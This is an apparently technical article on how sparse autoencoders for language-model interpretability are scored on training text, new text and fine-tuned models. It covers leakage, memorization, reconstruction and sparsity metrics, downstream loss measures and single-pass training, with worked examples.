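# Evaluating sparse autoencoders on their training activations, on new text and on fine-tuned models

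## Sparse autoencoders, and what it means to score one on its own training data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are used in interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers have trained them on models ranging from a one-layer toy transformer to GPT-4. They judge an SAE by how closely it rebuilds the activity, how few parts it needs to do so, how well the language model still works when the rebuilt activity replaces the original, and whether the parts have recognisable meanings. All of these scores depend on which language model is used and what text is run through it. Very often the text comes from the same source as the SAE's training data, and it is not obvious how well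 the resulting scores carry over to other text or to a later version of the model.

### Activation vectors and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model's state at one token is a list of $n$ numbers, the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, for which $n$ is 768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Researchers train SAEs on the output of either block or on the residual stream.

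Anyone who holds the model can record all of these numbers for any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. The trouble is that a single number rarely stands for a single thing. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the $n$-dimensional space, which works as long as few features are present at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, drew the practical consequence. If superposition is right, one may be able to recover the features by looking for a set of directions from which a sparse combination can rebuild each activation vector, and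 this is the older problem of sparse dictionary learning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the decomposition as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length one, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that direction is present, $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, and nearly all the $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ are zero for any one token.

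An SAE computes both halves of this with very little machinery. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, give the encoder and decoder as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

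The encoder matrix has $m$ rows, with $m$ much larger than $n$, and each row produces one number. The function $\sigma$ sets most of those numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and adds up the results. Lieberum and colleagues call each of the $m$ hidden units a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concept that a latent is supposed to represent. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that every unit represents a concept. "Dictionary" refers to the set of directions and, loosely, to the whole SAE.

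### Enforcing sparsity

Training minimises the squared error $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$, but this alone would not produce useful latents, because reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches $n$. That number must therefore be limited, and three methods are in common use.

The oldest puts a ReLU in the place of $\sigma$ (negative values become zero, positive values pass) and adds a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, the L1 norm:

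$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents, but the penalty also shrinks the values of those that stay active. Suppose a single latent is active and its ideal value is $a$. The loss as a function of the value $z$ is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, below the ideal value even when the dictionary has found exactly the right direction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, checked for this by fixing which latents were active and re-optimising only their values. In ReLU dictionaries, the values tended to increase.

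Gao and colleagues use TopK instead, which keeps the $k$ largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then only the squared error, and the shrinkage disappears. But every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however much or little there is to represent, which Gao and colleagues think is probably suboptimal. They also found that raising $k$ slightly above its training value at test time lowers the error, but raising it further makes the error substantially worse, which they describe as "some sort of overfitting to the value k".

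JumpReLU, the choice in Gemma Scope, gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$. A value above the threshold passes unchanged and anything below becomes zero. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0.$$

The number of active latents doesn't change when a threshold changes very slightly, so ordinary gradient descent can't use it to train the thresholds. Lieberum and colleagues use an approximate gradient instead (a straight-through estimator). The number of active latents can differ from token to token, and it can also drift when the text changes, because the thresholds are fixed after training. The same is true of ReLU dictionaries, but a TopK dictionary activates $k$ latents for each token on any text.

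A transcoder has the same encoder, sparse hidden layer and decoder as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore replace the whole MLP layer, whereas an SAE only reconstructs a single activation vector.

### Which model, and which text

A researcher fits a dictionary on the activations of a language model, $M_0$, as it processes text from a source, $D_0$, such as The Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text from many places. $D_0^{\text{train}}$ is the portion that supplied the training activations, and $D_0^{\text{new}}$ is a fresh portion that was not used to fit the dictionary or to choose it over alternatives. $S(M, D)$ is the dictionary's score when it is later evaluated on a model $M$ processing text $D$. There are four cases to distinguish.

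| Condition | Model | Text | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training activations | $M_0$ | $D_0^{\text{train}}$ | How well the fit succeeded |
| Held-out text | $M_0$ | $D_0^{\text{new}}$ | Whether the fit holds on more text of the same kind |
| Other text | $M_0$ | a source other than $D_0$ | Whether it holds for other languages, subjects or formats |
| Changed model | a fine-tuned or chat version of $M_0$ | any | Whether it holds after the model's weights have moved |

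The generalization gap is $S(M_0, D_0^{\text{new}}) - S(M_0, D_0^{\text{train}})$. For a score that measures error, a positive gap means the dictionary does worse on text outside its training data.

Published evaluations do not always fit clearly into one of these rows. Unless they note otherwise, Lieberum and colleagues score their SAEs on "sequences from the same distribution as the SAE training data", which by itself could describe either of the first two rows. They also score them on subsets of The Pile, which was not their training source, and on responses written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. That last test changes both the model and the text, so either could cause a drop in score.

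A benchmark can report scores measured under different conditions on the same results page. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained their own dictionaries on 500 million tokens of The Pile, in passages of 1,024 tokens. They measured sparsity and loss recovered (how well the language model still predicts text) on 128-token passages from a different collection, OpenWebText, but measured interpretability on The Pile. The benchmark can still serve its main purpose of comparing SAE designs, because it treats them all identically. But a single dictionary's loss recovered and interpretability score come from different text collections, and only the interpretability score was measured on the collection used for training.

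### Leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. Measured performance is usually too high as a result, because the relationship is missing in the cases the scientific claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. In their own case study of civil war prediction, complex models had seemed far superior to the decades-old method of logistic regression, but the advantage vanished once they corrected the errors.

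Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy has three top-level categories. The first is a lack of clean separation between training and test data. The crudest case is having no test set, and others include pre-processing or selecting features on the full dataset and having duplicates on both sides of the split. The second is using illegitimate features, meaning inputs that would not be available in real use or that give the answer away. Their example is a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether the patient took drugs for hypertension. The third is a test set that does not come from the distribution of scientific interest, as when researchers test on the same patients they trained on, or test in one hospital and make claims about others.

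Kapoor and Narayanan had prediction models in mind, so this has to be adapted for dictionaries. Scoring an SAE on its training activations is a clear case of a missing test set. It is also easy to make the same mistake in subtler ways. A researcher who trains a dozen dictionaries with different values of $\lambda$, picks the one that scores best on a sample of text and then reports that score has used the sample for selection. Duplicates are also a concern in web text and code, where licence notices recur nearly word for word from file to file. In one of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues cut the first 150 characters from GitHub files, which they described as a crude attempt to avoid such headers.

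The illegitimate-features category barely applies here. An SAE's input is the vector it has to reconstruct, and that vector is also available whenever the SAE is used. A transcoder's input differs from its target, but it is also available in use.

I think that, for most practical purposes, whether a test set comes from the wrong distribution depends on the claim it is used to support.

Suppose a team wants to use a dictionary on chat transcripts. If they report its score on The Pile as evidence that it will work on those transcripts, the evaluation has the third kind of leakage, but the same score is valid evidence that the dictionary reconstructs activations on The Pile. Kapoor and Narayanan draw a related distinction between leakage and failure to generalise to another population. Under that distinction, a low score on chat transcripts would be a limitation of the dictionary rather than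 an error in the evaluation.

The third category also covers test samples that are not independent of the training samples. Activations can have this problem because neighbouring tokens in a document share most of their context. SAE training usually shuffles activations (Lieberum and colleagues do so in buckets of about a million), so splitting them into training and test sets after the shuffle would put tokens from the same document in both, much like having slides from one patient in both sets. Splitting by document avoids this.

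### Memorizing without labels

The choice of text for scoring a sparse autoencoder can matter because the dictionary can memorize its training data. This problem differs from leakage in supervised prediction, which gives a model information about the label that it won't have in use. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it has no hidden label to leak.

For an extreme example, take $N$ training vectors and a dictionary with $N$ latents, no biases, and TopK with $k = 1$. Let latent $i$ have the direction $\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{x}_i / \|\mathbf{x}_i\|$ in both encoder and decoder. Given training vector $\mathbf{x}_j$, latent $j$ has the largest value, $\|\mathbf{x}_j\|$, so the output is exactly $\mathbf{x}_j$. The training score is perfect, with one active latent per token. Given a new vector at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest stored direction, the dictionary loses a fraction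 $\sin^2\varphi$ of its squared length, which is three quarters at 60 degrees. Scoring the dictionary on held-out text would immediately reveal this error.

Comparing reconstruction on training and new activations would not expose the limiting case that Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide dictionary whose directions fill the space densely. In that case, the angle between any vector and its nearest dictionary direction shrinks to zero, so reconstruction is perfect everywhere even though the dictionary has no structure worth studying. A small generalization gap is therefore evidence against memorization, but not evidence that the latents mean anything.

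Real dictionaries have far fewer than one latent per training vector. The 16-million-latent dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations had about 2,500 tokens for each latent, and the widest SAEBench dictionaries had roughly 7,600. Wholesale memorization of the kind above is impossible at those ratios, but some latents get far fewer examples than the average. In one of their runs, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that each fired on about one token in ten million. A latent that rare would get some 50 examples in a run of 500 million tokens. If memorization happens anywhere, it is presumably in latents like these, and it would barely affect an average over all tokens. The problem is worse in wider dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows more slowly than the number of latents,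 so a wider dictionary trained to convergence has less data per latent. Overfitting was also among the reasons Bricken and colleagues turned from standard dictionary-learning methods to SAEs.

What a dictionary contains depends on its training text, even if it memorizes nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that the purpose of training an SAE is to get the latents, not the reconstructions. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Training on a corpus without Arabic would not have favored forming that latent. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that latents "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", with no relevance to what the network does. They tested for this by removing the latent's contribution during the model's forward pass. The model's predictions of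 Arabic text got worse, so the network was using that direction.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second dictionary, using different tokens and a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random seed. It contained a matching Arabic latent, whose correlation with the original was 0.91. This is decent evidence that the latent is not an accident of one sample, though they chose it partly because it was easy to analyse. Both transformers were trained on the same dataset, and the comparison doesn't show what a dictionary would contain if it were trained on chat transcripts, for example.

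## How reconstruction, sparsity and downstream loss are computed, and how each reacts to new data

To score a dictionary, a researcher runs text through the language model, records the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at each token, and feeds it to the dictionary to get the latent values $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Reconstruction error and sparsity are computed from these vectors alone. Downstream scores also require splicing, which means running the language model again with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$, so that the later layers compute from the reconstruction. The dictionary's weights stay fixed, so any change in a score on new data must come from the activation vectors, the later layers, the text that the model is predicting, or the score's denominator. The denominator is easy to overlook, and it can change a score by a factor of two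 or more even when the dictionary works equally well.

### Squared error and its denominator

The mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. It has no denominator, so it depends on how long the vectors are. Typical lengths differ by orders of magnitude between layers, as Lieberum and colleagues note, and an MSE of 5 means little on its own.

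MSE depends on the length of the vectors, so researchers usually rescale them, though not all in the same way. Lieberum and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues divide every vector by one fixed number, chosen so that the average squared length in training is 1. If new text or a fine-tuned model then produces vectors that are 10% longer, the MSE rises by 21%, even if the dictionary loses the same fraction of each vector as before. Gao and colleagues instead subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates, then rescale it to length 1, so their MSE doesn't change with vector length. This makes scores on different texts easier to compare, but readers can't tell from the score whether the lengths have changed.

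The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the error with that of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}.$$

A perfect dictionary gets 0, and a dictionary no better than guessing the mean gets 1. Values above 1 are possible. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the paper that introduced JumpReLU dictionaries, describe the guess as "the dataset mean", which is unambiguous as long as there is only one dataset. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, specify the mean of the training activations. On new text the two can differ. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{train}}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{new}}$ be the mean activations on the training text and the new text, and let $V_{\text{new}}$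 be the variance of the new activations around their own mean. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\|\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{train}}\|_2^2 = V_{\text{new}} + \|\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{new}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{train}}\|_2^2.$$

If FVU is computed with the training mean, its denominator includes an extra term that grows as the mean activation on the new text moves away from the training mean. This term lowers FVU, so the shift itself improves the dictionary's score even when the reconstruction error is the same.

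Suppose the squared error on new text is 2, the variance of the new activations is 10, the squared distance between the two means is 6, and the variance of the training activations was 20. FVU is then 0.20 with the new mean, 0.125 with the training mean, and 0.10 if the evaluator keeps the whole denominator from training. All three choices are defensible. Keeping the training denominator turns FVU into a rescaled MSE, which is convenient for checking whether the error itself went up. Recomputing everything on the new text gives the most demanding baseline, but FVU can then rise just because the text is more uniform. Activations on a collection of very similar files probably vary less than activations on general web text, so the same squared error is a larger share of their variance. A comparison between texts is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports which mean and variance they used.

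### A few very large vectors

Squaring gives long vectors a lot of weight. Language models often produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, especially the first position of a passage. Delisle and Tan found that, in the middle layers of the models they studied, these massive activations caused the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, to account for 70% to 99.9% of all activation variance.

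Let $w_1$ be its share of the variance. FVU then splits exactly into a part along that direction and a part for everything else, which Delisle and Tan call content:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

The dictionaries rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the content error is larger than the reported error by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that factor was roughly 890. The dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. These scores come from held-out activations, so testing on unseen text doesn't fix the problem.

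It also affects comparisons between texts, because the number of outlier tokens depends on how the evaluator splits the text into passages. Suppose the first token of each passage has a squared distance of 10,000 from the mean and every other token has a squared distance of 1. Suppose also that a dictionary reconstructs the first token exactly and loses half the variance of the others. In passages of 1,024 tokens, FVU is $511.5 / 11{,}023$, or about 4.6%. In passages of 128 tokens, it is $63.5 / 10{,}127$, or about 0.6%. FVU is about seven times lower on the short passages, even though the dictionary reconstructs ordinary tokens equally badly in both cases. This effect could go unnoticed when comparing long training documents with short chat messages.

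The error can also go the other way. Lieberum and colleagues left the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a sequence out of their training data. A dictionary that was not trained on these tokens' vectors may reconstruct them badly, and because the vectors are large, they would then inflate the average error. Karvonen and colleagues mask the special tokens in all their evaluations for this reason. Masking is sensible but not always enough. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%. An evaluator can check for the problem by computing $w_1$ on both texts, and can report the content FVU where $w_1$ is large.

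### L0 when the encoder has a fixed count or a fixed threshold

Sparsity is the average number of active latents per token,

$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0.$$

There is no denominator here, and the later layers play no part. Only the activation vectors and the encoder's rule for choosing latents matter.

With TopK, L0 equals $k$ on any text. (Gao and colleagues' code also sets negative values to zero, which could leave fewer than $k$ active, but they report that the $k$ largest values are almost always positive.) If the new text contains something the dictionary has no direction for, the encoder still selects the $k$ latents that fit best. Because L0 is fixed, any damage from the shift has to appear in the reconstruction error and the downstream scores. This is convenient in one respect, since the evaluator has one fewer number to compare.

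In ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, L0 depends on how many pre-activations (the numbers that the encoder rows produce) exceed a fixed threshold, which is zero for ReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why a threshold above zero helps. A feature's pre-activation is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent, but the low values are not always negative, because other features partly overlap with the same direction. ReLU lets the small positive values through as false positives, while JumpReLU's threshold removes them.

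On new text, both high and low pre-activations can shift. More overlap between features produces more small positive values, which raises the L0 of a ReLU dictionary. A JumpReLU dictionary filters out most of these values, but it will also drop a feature that is present in a weaker or slightly rotated form. If the input vectors get longer and the biases are small, the pre-activations grow in proportion and more of them cross a fixed threshold. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking of latents, so a TopK dictionary would pick the same ones.

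BatchTopK combines the two approaches. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) train a dictionary by keeping the $n \times k$ largest latent values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so tokens average $k$ active latents but individual tokens can have more or fewer. In one of their dictionaries, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The tokens with very few active latents were mostly beginning-of-sequence tokens.

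After training, they replace the batch rule with one threshold for all latents. They find it by taking the smallest positive latent value in each of a number of batches and averaging:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\big[\min\{z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) \mid z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) > 0\}\big],$$

where $z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X})$ is the value of latent $j$ at token $i$ of batch $\mathbf{X}$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the reason for the change: a token's active latents should not depend on which other tokens happen to be in its batch. The practice is still current. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a threshold estimated from training-time statistics and calls it an equivalent form of the batch rule. That is a fair description on text like the training text. On other text the latent values can have a different distribution, and then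 the threshold no longer gives an average of $k$.

A BatchTopK dictionary in normal use behaves like a JumpReLU dictionary, so its L0 can drift even though its name suggests a fixed count. If an evaluator leaves the batch rule on, the average L0 stays at $k$, but the scores depend on the make-up of the batch, because tokens with large latent values leave fewer active latents for the others. Two evaluations of the same dictionary on the same new text could therefore give different L0 and error only because one left the batch rule on and the other didn't.

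A related experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that extra active latents may help little when L0 drifts upward. They took dictionaries trained with TopK and replaced TopK with a fixed threshold at test time. When the threshold gave fewer active latents than the training value of $k$, the error was the same as with TopK at that average count. When it gave more, the error was higher than with TopK. This difference disappeared when they trained on a sum of two TopK losses, one at $k$ and one at $4k$. They varied the threshold, not the text, so this is only indirect evidence about what happens when new text raises L0.

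### A toy example

A simple example illustrates how L0 and error interact. Suppose all activation vectors have length 1, each latent uses the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, the biases are zero, and the relevant directions are at right angles. In the training data, every vector lies exactly along one learned direction. One latent fires with value 1 and reconstructs the vector perfectly, so L0 is 1.0 and the error is zero.

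On new data, 80% of the vectors are still like this. The other 20% have a cosine of 0.6 with one learned direction and are orthogonal to the rest of the dictionary, so the matching latent has a pre-activation of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the latent fires and recovers $0.6^2 = 0.36$ of the squared length, which leaves an error of 0.64. The average error over all vectors is $0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.128$. With a threshold of 0.7, the latent stays off, so the reconstruction is zero and the error is 1. The average error rises to $0.2 \times 1 = 0.20$, and L0 falls to 0.8 because a fifth of the vectors have no active latent.

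| Data | Encoder | L0 | Uncentred FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | any of the three below | 1.0 | 0 |
| New | threshold 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.128 |
| New | threshold 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| New | TopK with $k = 1$ | 1.0 | 0.128 |

"Uncentred" means the denominator is the average squared length, here 1, with no mean subtracted. Subtracting the mean would reduce the denominator to 1 minus the mean's squared length. If the mean's squared length were 0.5, every FVU in the table would double.

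Researchers generally prefer a lower L0 at the same error, but a drop in L0 on new data can mean that the dictionary is missing features. With threshold 0.7, L0 falls because the dictionary stops representing a fifth of the tokens, although L0 alone would make it look more efficient. L0 can also stay constant while the dictionary loses information. With threshold 0.5, this happens even though the dictionary loses nearly two thirds of each unfamiliar vector.

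L0 can rise if the unfamiliar vectors in the example also have a cosine of 0.1 with each of five other learned directions. Both thresholds remove these small activations, so the numbers above don't change. A plain ReLU keeps them, so each unfamiliar vector has six active latents. L0 doubles to 2.0, but FVU falls only from 0.128 to 0.118.

### Delta loss and KL divergence

FVU weighs all errors by their size, whether or not the language model would be affected by them. Splicing measures the effect on the model directly. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write $\text{CE}(\phi)$ for the cross-entropy when some function $\phi$ replaces the activation vector during the forward pass. In that notation,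 delta loss is

$$\Delta = \text{CE}(\hat{\mathbf{x}} \circ \mathbf{f}) - \text{CE}(\text{Id}),$$

the loss with the dictionary spliced in minus the loss of the untouched model. The unit is nats per token, and there is no denominator.

Delta loss also depends on the layers after the dictionary, so it can change when the earlier scores do not. If fine-tuning changes only those layers, the activation vectors on the same text are identical to the base model's, and so are MSE, FVU and L0. Delta loss can still change because the modified layers now process the reconstruction. The same FVU can also correspond to different delta losses depending on where in the network the dictionary is placed. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable between dictionaries for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but that delta loss was consistently higher for the residual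 stream. They conjecture that this is because all communication from earlier layers to later ones passes through the residual stream, whereas a single MLP or attention block contributes only a small part of it.

Delta loss depends on which token happens to come next in the text. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the model's whole prediction with and without the dictionary:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}\sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

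where $p$ is the original model's probability for each possible next token $v$, and $q$ is the probability after splicing. It is zero only if the predictions are identical, and never negative.

Suppose there are three possible next tokens with original probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and splicing changes them to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. KL is about 0.17 nats. If the text continues with the first token, the delta loss at that position is zero. If it continues with the third, the delta loss is −0.69, and the damaged prediction looks like an improvement. Such cases matter most on text that the model already predicts badly. The two measures agree on average on text sampled from the model's own probabilities, because the next token then comes from $p$. The less a text resembles such samples, the less reason there is to treat delta loss as a measure of how much the predictions changed. Reporting both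 measures takes little extra compute, since they come from the same two runs of the model.

Gao and colleagues found a clean power-law relationship between MSE and both downstream measures when they held L0 fixed and changed only the dictionary size. The relationship no longer held when they raised $k$ at test time, which worsened downstream loss less than MSE. It can also fail when the dictionary design changes. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK dictionaries had lower MSE than JumpReLU ones at every sparsity level tested, but lower delta loss only at the sparsest level.

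*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that squared error doesn't fully capture downstream loss. Karvonen trained dictionaries on MSE as usual, then used a mixture of KL and MSE for the last 25 million tokens, which cut delta loss by 20% to 50%. Other small corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little. Karvonen takes this as a sign that dictionaries trained on MSE share an easily corrected source of error. Training on KL alone tended to make MSE worse, since more than one internal state can lead to the same predictions. A stable FVU on new text is therefore weak evidence that downstream loss is stable, and the later sections on chat models report cases where the two diverge.

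### Loss recovered and the problem with zero ablation

Is a delta loss of 0.1 nats large or small? Loss recovered is an attempt to answer this by putting delta loss on a percentage scale. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{\mathbf{x}} \circ \mathbf{f}) - \text{CE}(\text{Id})}{\text{CE}(\zeta) - \text{CE}(\text{Id})},$$

where $\zeta$ replaces every activation vector with zeros (zero ablation). A dictionary that always outputs zero gets 0%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

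All three cross-entropies depend on the text and the model, so loss recovered can change while delta loss stays the same. If splicing raises the loss by 0.1 nats on each of two texts, and zero ablation raises it by 10 nats on the first and 4 on the second, loss recovered is 99% on the first and 97.5% on the second. The second score is lower because zero ablation raises the loss less on that text, not because the autoencoder performs worse.

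Gao and colleagues raise the more serious objection that zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even a dictionary that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can get a high score. If the residual stream is zero at every position, the later layers receive no information about the text, and the model makes the same prediction everywhere. A reconstruction that preserved little more than the identity of the current token would probably give a much lower loss. The baseline is less extreme for a single MLP layer, because zeroing its output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. Replacing the residual stream with its mean instead of zero wouldn't solve the problem, because the later layers would still get the same vector at every position.

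Gao and colleagues' own largest dictionary, which has 16 million latents, illustrates the objection. With it spliced into GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2%. They propose instead measuring how much pretraining compute would produce a language model with the same loss, which in this case was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Computing this requires a curve of loss against pretraining compute for models of the same family. One finds the compute at which the curve reaches the spliced model's loss, then divides it by the original model's compute. The result can look much worse than loss recovered because language models improve slowly with compute. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a model with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher. That increase is tiny compared with the increase from zero ablation, but it can account for much of the difference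 between a strong model and a weak one.

The compute scale gives a better sense of what the dictionary is missing, but it is harder to use because few researchers outside the large companies have a suite of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute. The curve of loss against compute is also specific to one kind of text, so an evaluation on code or Arabic would need its own curve. The scale is even harder to interpret for a chat model, because instruction tuning changes the loss in ways unrelated to pretraining compute. In most transfer experiments, the practical option is to report delta loss, the untouched model's loss and the zero-ablation loss on each text. Readers can then calculate loss recovered and see which of its components changed.

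### Comparing dictionaries at the same sparsity

A dictionary can usually reach lower error by using more active latents, so researchers train several at different sparsity levels and plot error or downstream loss against L0. These plots are called sparsity–fidelity curves, and one method beats another if it has less error at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training dictionaries at L0 values ranging from 20 to 200 for such comparisons, because many other scores also depend on sparsity.

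On new text, a TopK dictionary can only move up or down on this plot, while dictionaries with thresholds can also move sideways because their L0 can change. A JumpReLU dictionary that had an L0 of 80 on its training text may have 60 on the new text, and comparing its error there with that of a TopK dictionary with $k = 80$ would be unfair because the JumpReLU dictionary uses fewer latents. Sparsity can also be mismatched on familiar text. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the original comparison of JumpReLU with TopK used the JumpReLU dictionaries closest to a target L0, some of which differed significantly in sparsity from their competitors. The remedy on new text is to measure L0 again and compare the curves at the new values.

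Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity–fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating a dictionary, and their benchmark supports this. Matryoshka BatchTopK dictionaries, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, had worse curves than TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries but did best on five of the eight metrics in the L0 range from 40 to 200, including tests of whether separate concepts have separate latents. These results compare different designs on the same data, so they don't establish that a single dictionary's other scores would stop tracking its position on the curve when the text changes. They do make it risky to assume that a dictionary which keeps its position has also kept its useful latents.

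## Unseen text from the same source

A dictionary trained on billions of activation vectors should score about the same on new text from the same source as on its training text. Most large training runs go through their data only once, so the dictionary has little chance to memorise any of it. A short argument makes this fairly exact and shows when to expect a gap.

### The running loss in single-pass training

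At step $t$ of training, the program takes a batch of vectors $B_t$, computes the loss of the current dictionary $\theta_{t-1}$ on that batch, and only then uses the gradient to change the weights to $\theta_t$. The weights $\theta_{t-1}$ depend on earlier batches and on nothing else. If $B_t$ is a fresh, independent sample from the source $D_0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_{t-1}; B_t)\,\big|\,\theta_{t-1}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\sim D_0}\,\ell(\theta_{t-1}; \mathbf{x}).$$

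So the loss in the training log is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. To get a training score, someone would have to score $B_t$ again with later weights. An average of the logged loss over the last few thousand steps is, if anything, slightly too high for the final weights, because the weights were still improving during those steps.

Single-pass training is common for large dictionaries. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million latents and was trained for one pass through the data. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues had many training jobs share servers that streamed activations from disk. A server could loop through the dataset again for a job that had fallen behind, but each job skipped the batches it had already processed.

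The independence assumption does not quite hold. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in buckets of about a million and trained on batches of 4,096, so each bucket supplies roughly 244 batches. A document of 1,000 tokens contributes about four tokens to each batch. By the last batch, the dictionary has trained on nearly all of that document's other tokens, so its loss on that batch may be a little lower than it would be on a new document. Anyone with the training log could check this by comparing the loss at the start and end of each bucket.

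The loss logged during training can also differ from the score an evaluator would report. It may include a sparsity penalty, and a BatchTopK dictionary keeps the largest activations across each batch in training but applies a fixed threshold afterwards. The two numbers are comparable only if both measure reconstruction error alone and use the same rule for selecting activations.

### Repeated passes and small corpora

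The argument fails on the second pass, because the weights already depend on every batch. If the training loss drops suddenly at the start of the second epoch, the dictionary has fitted something specific to those vectors. The dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors for one to three epochs, and the larger ones took longer to converge. Curves of error against sparsity after each epoch can show convergence, but only a held-out curve can show whether the later epochs helped on new text.

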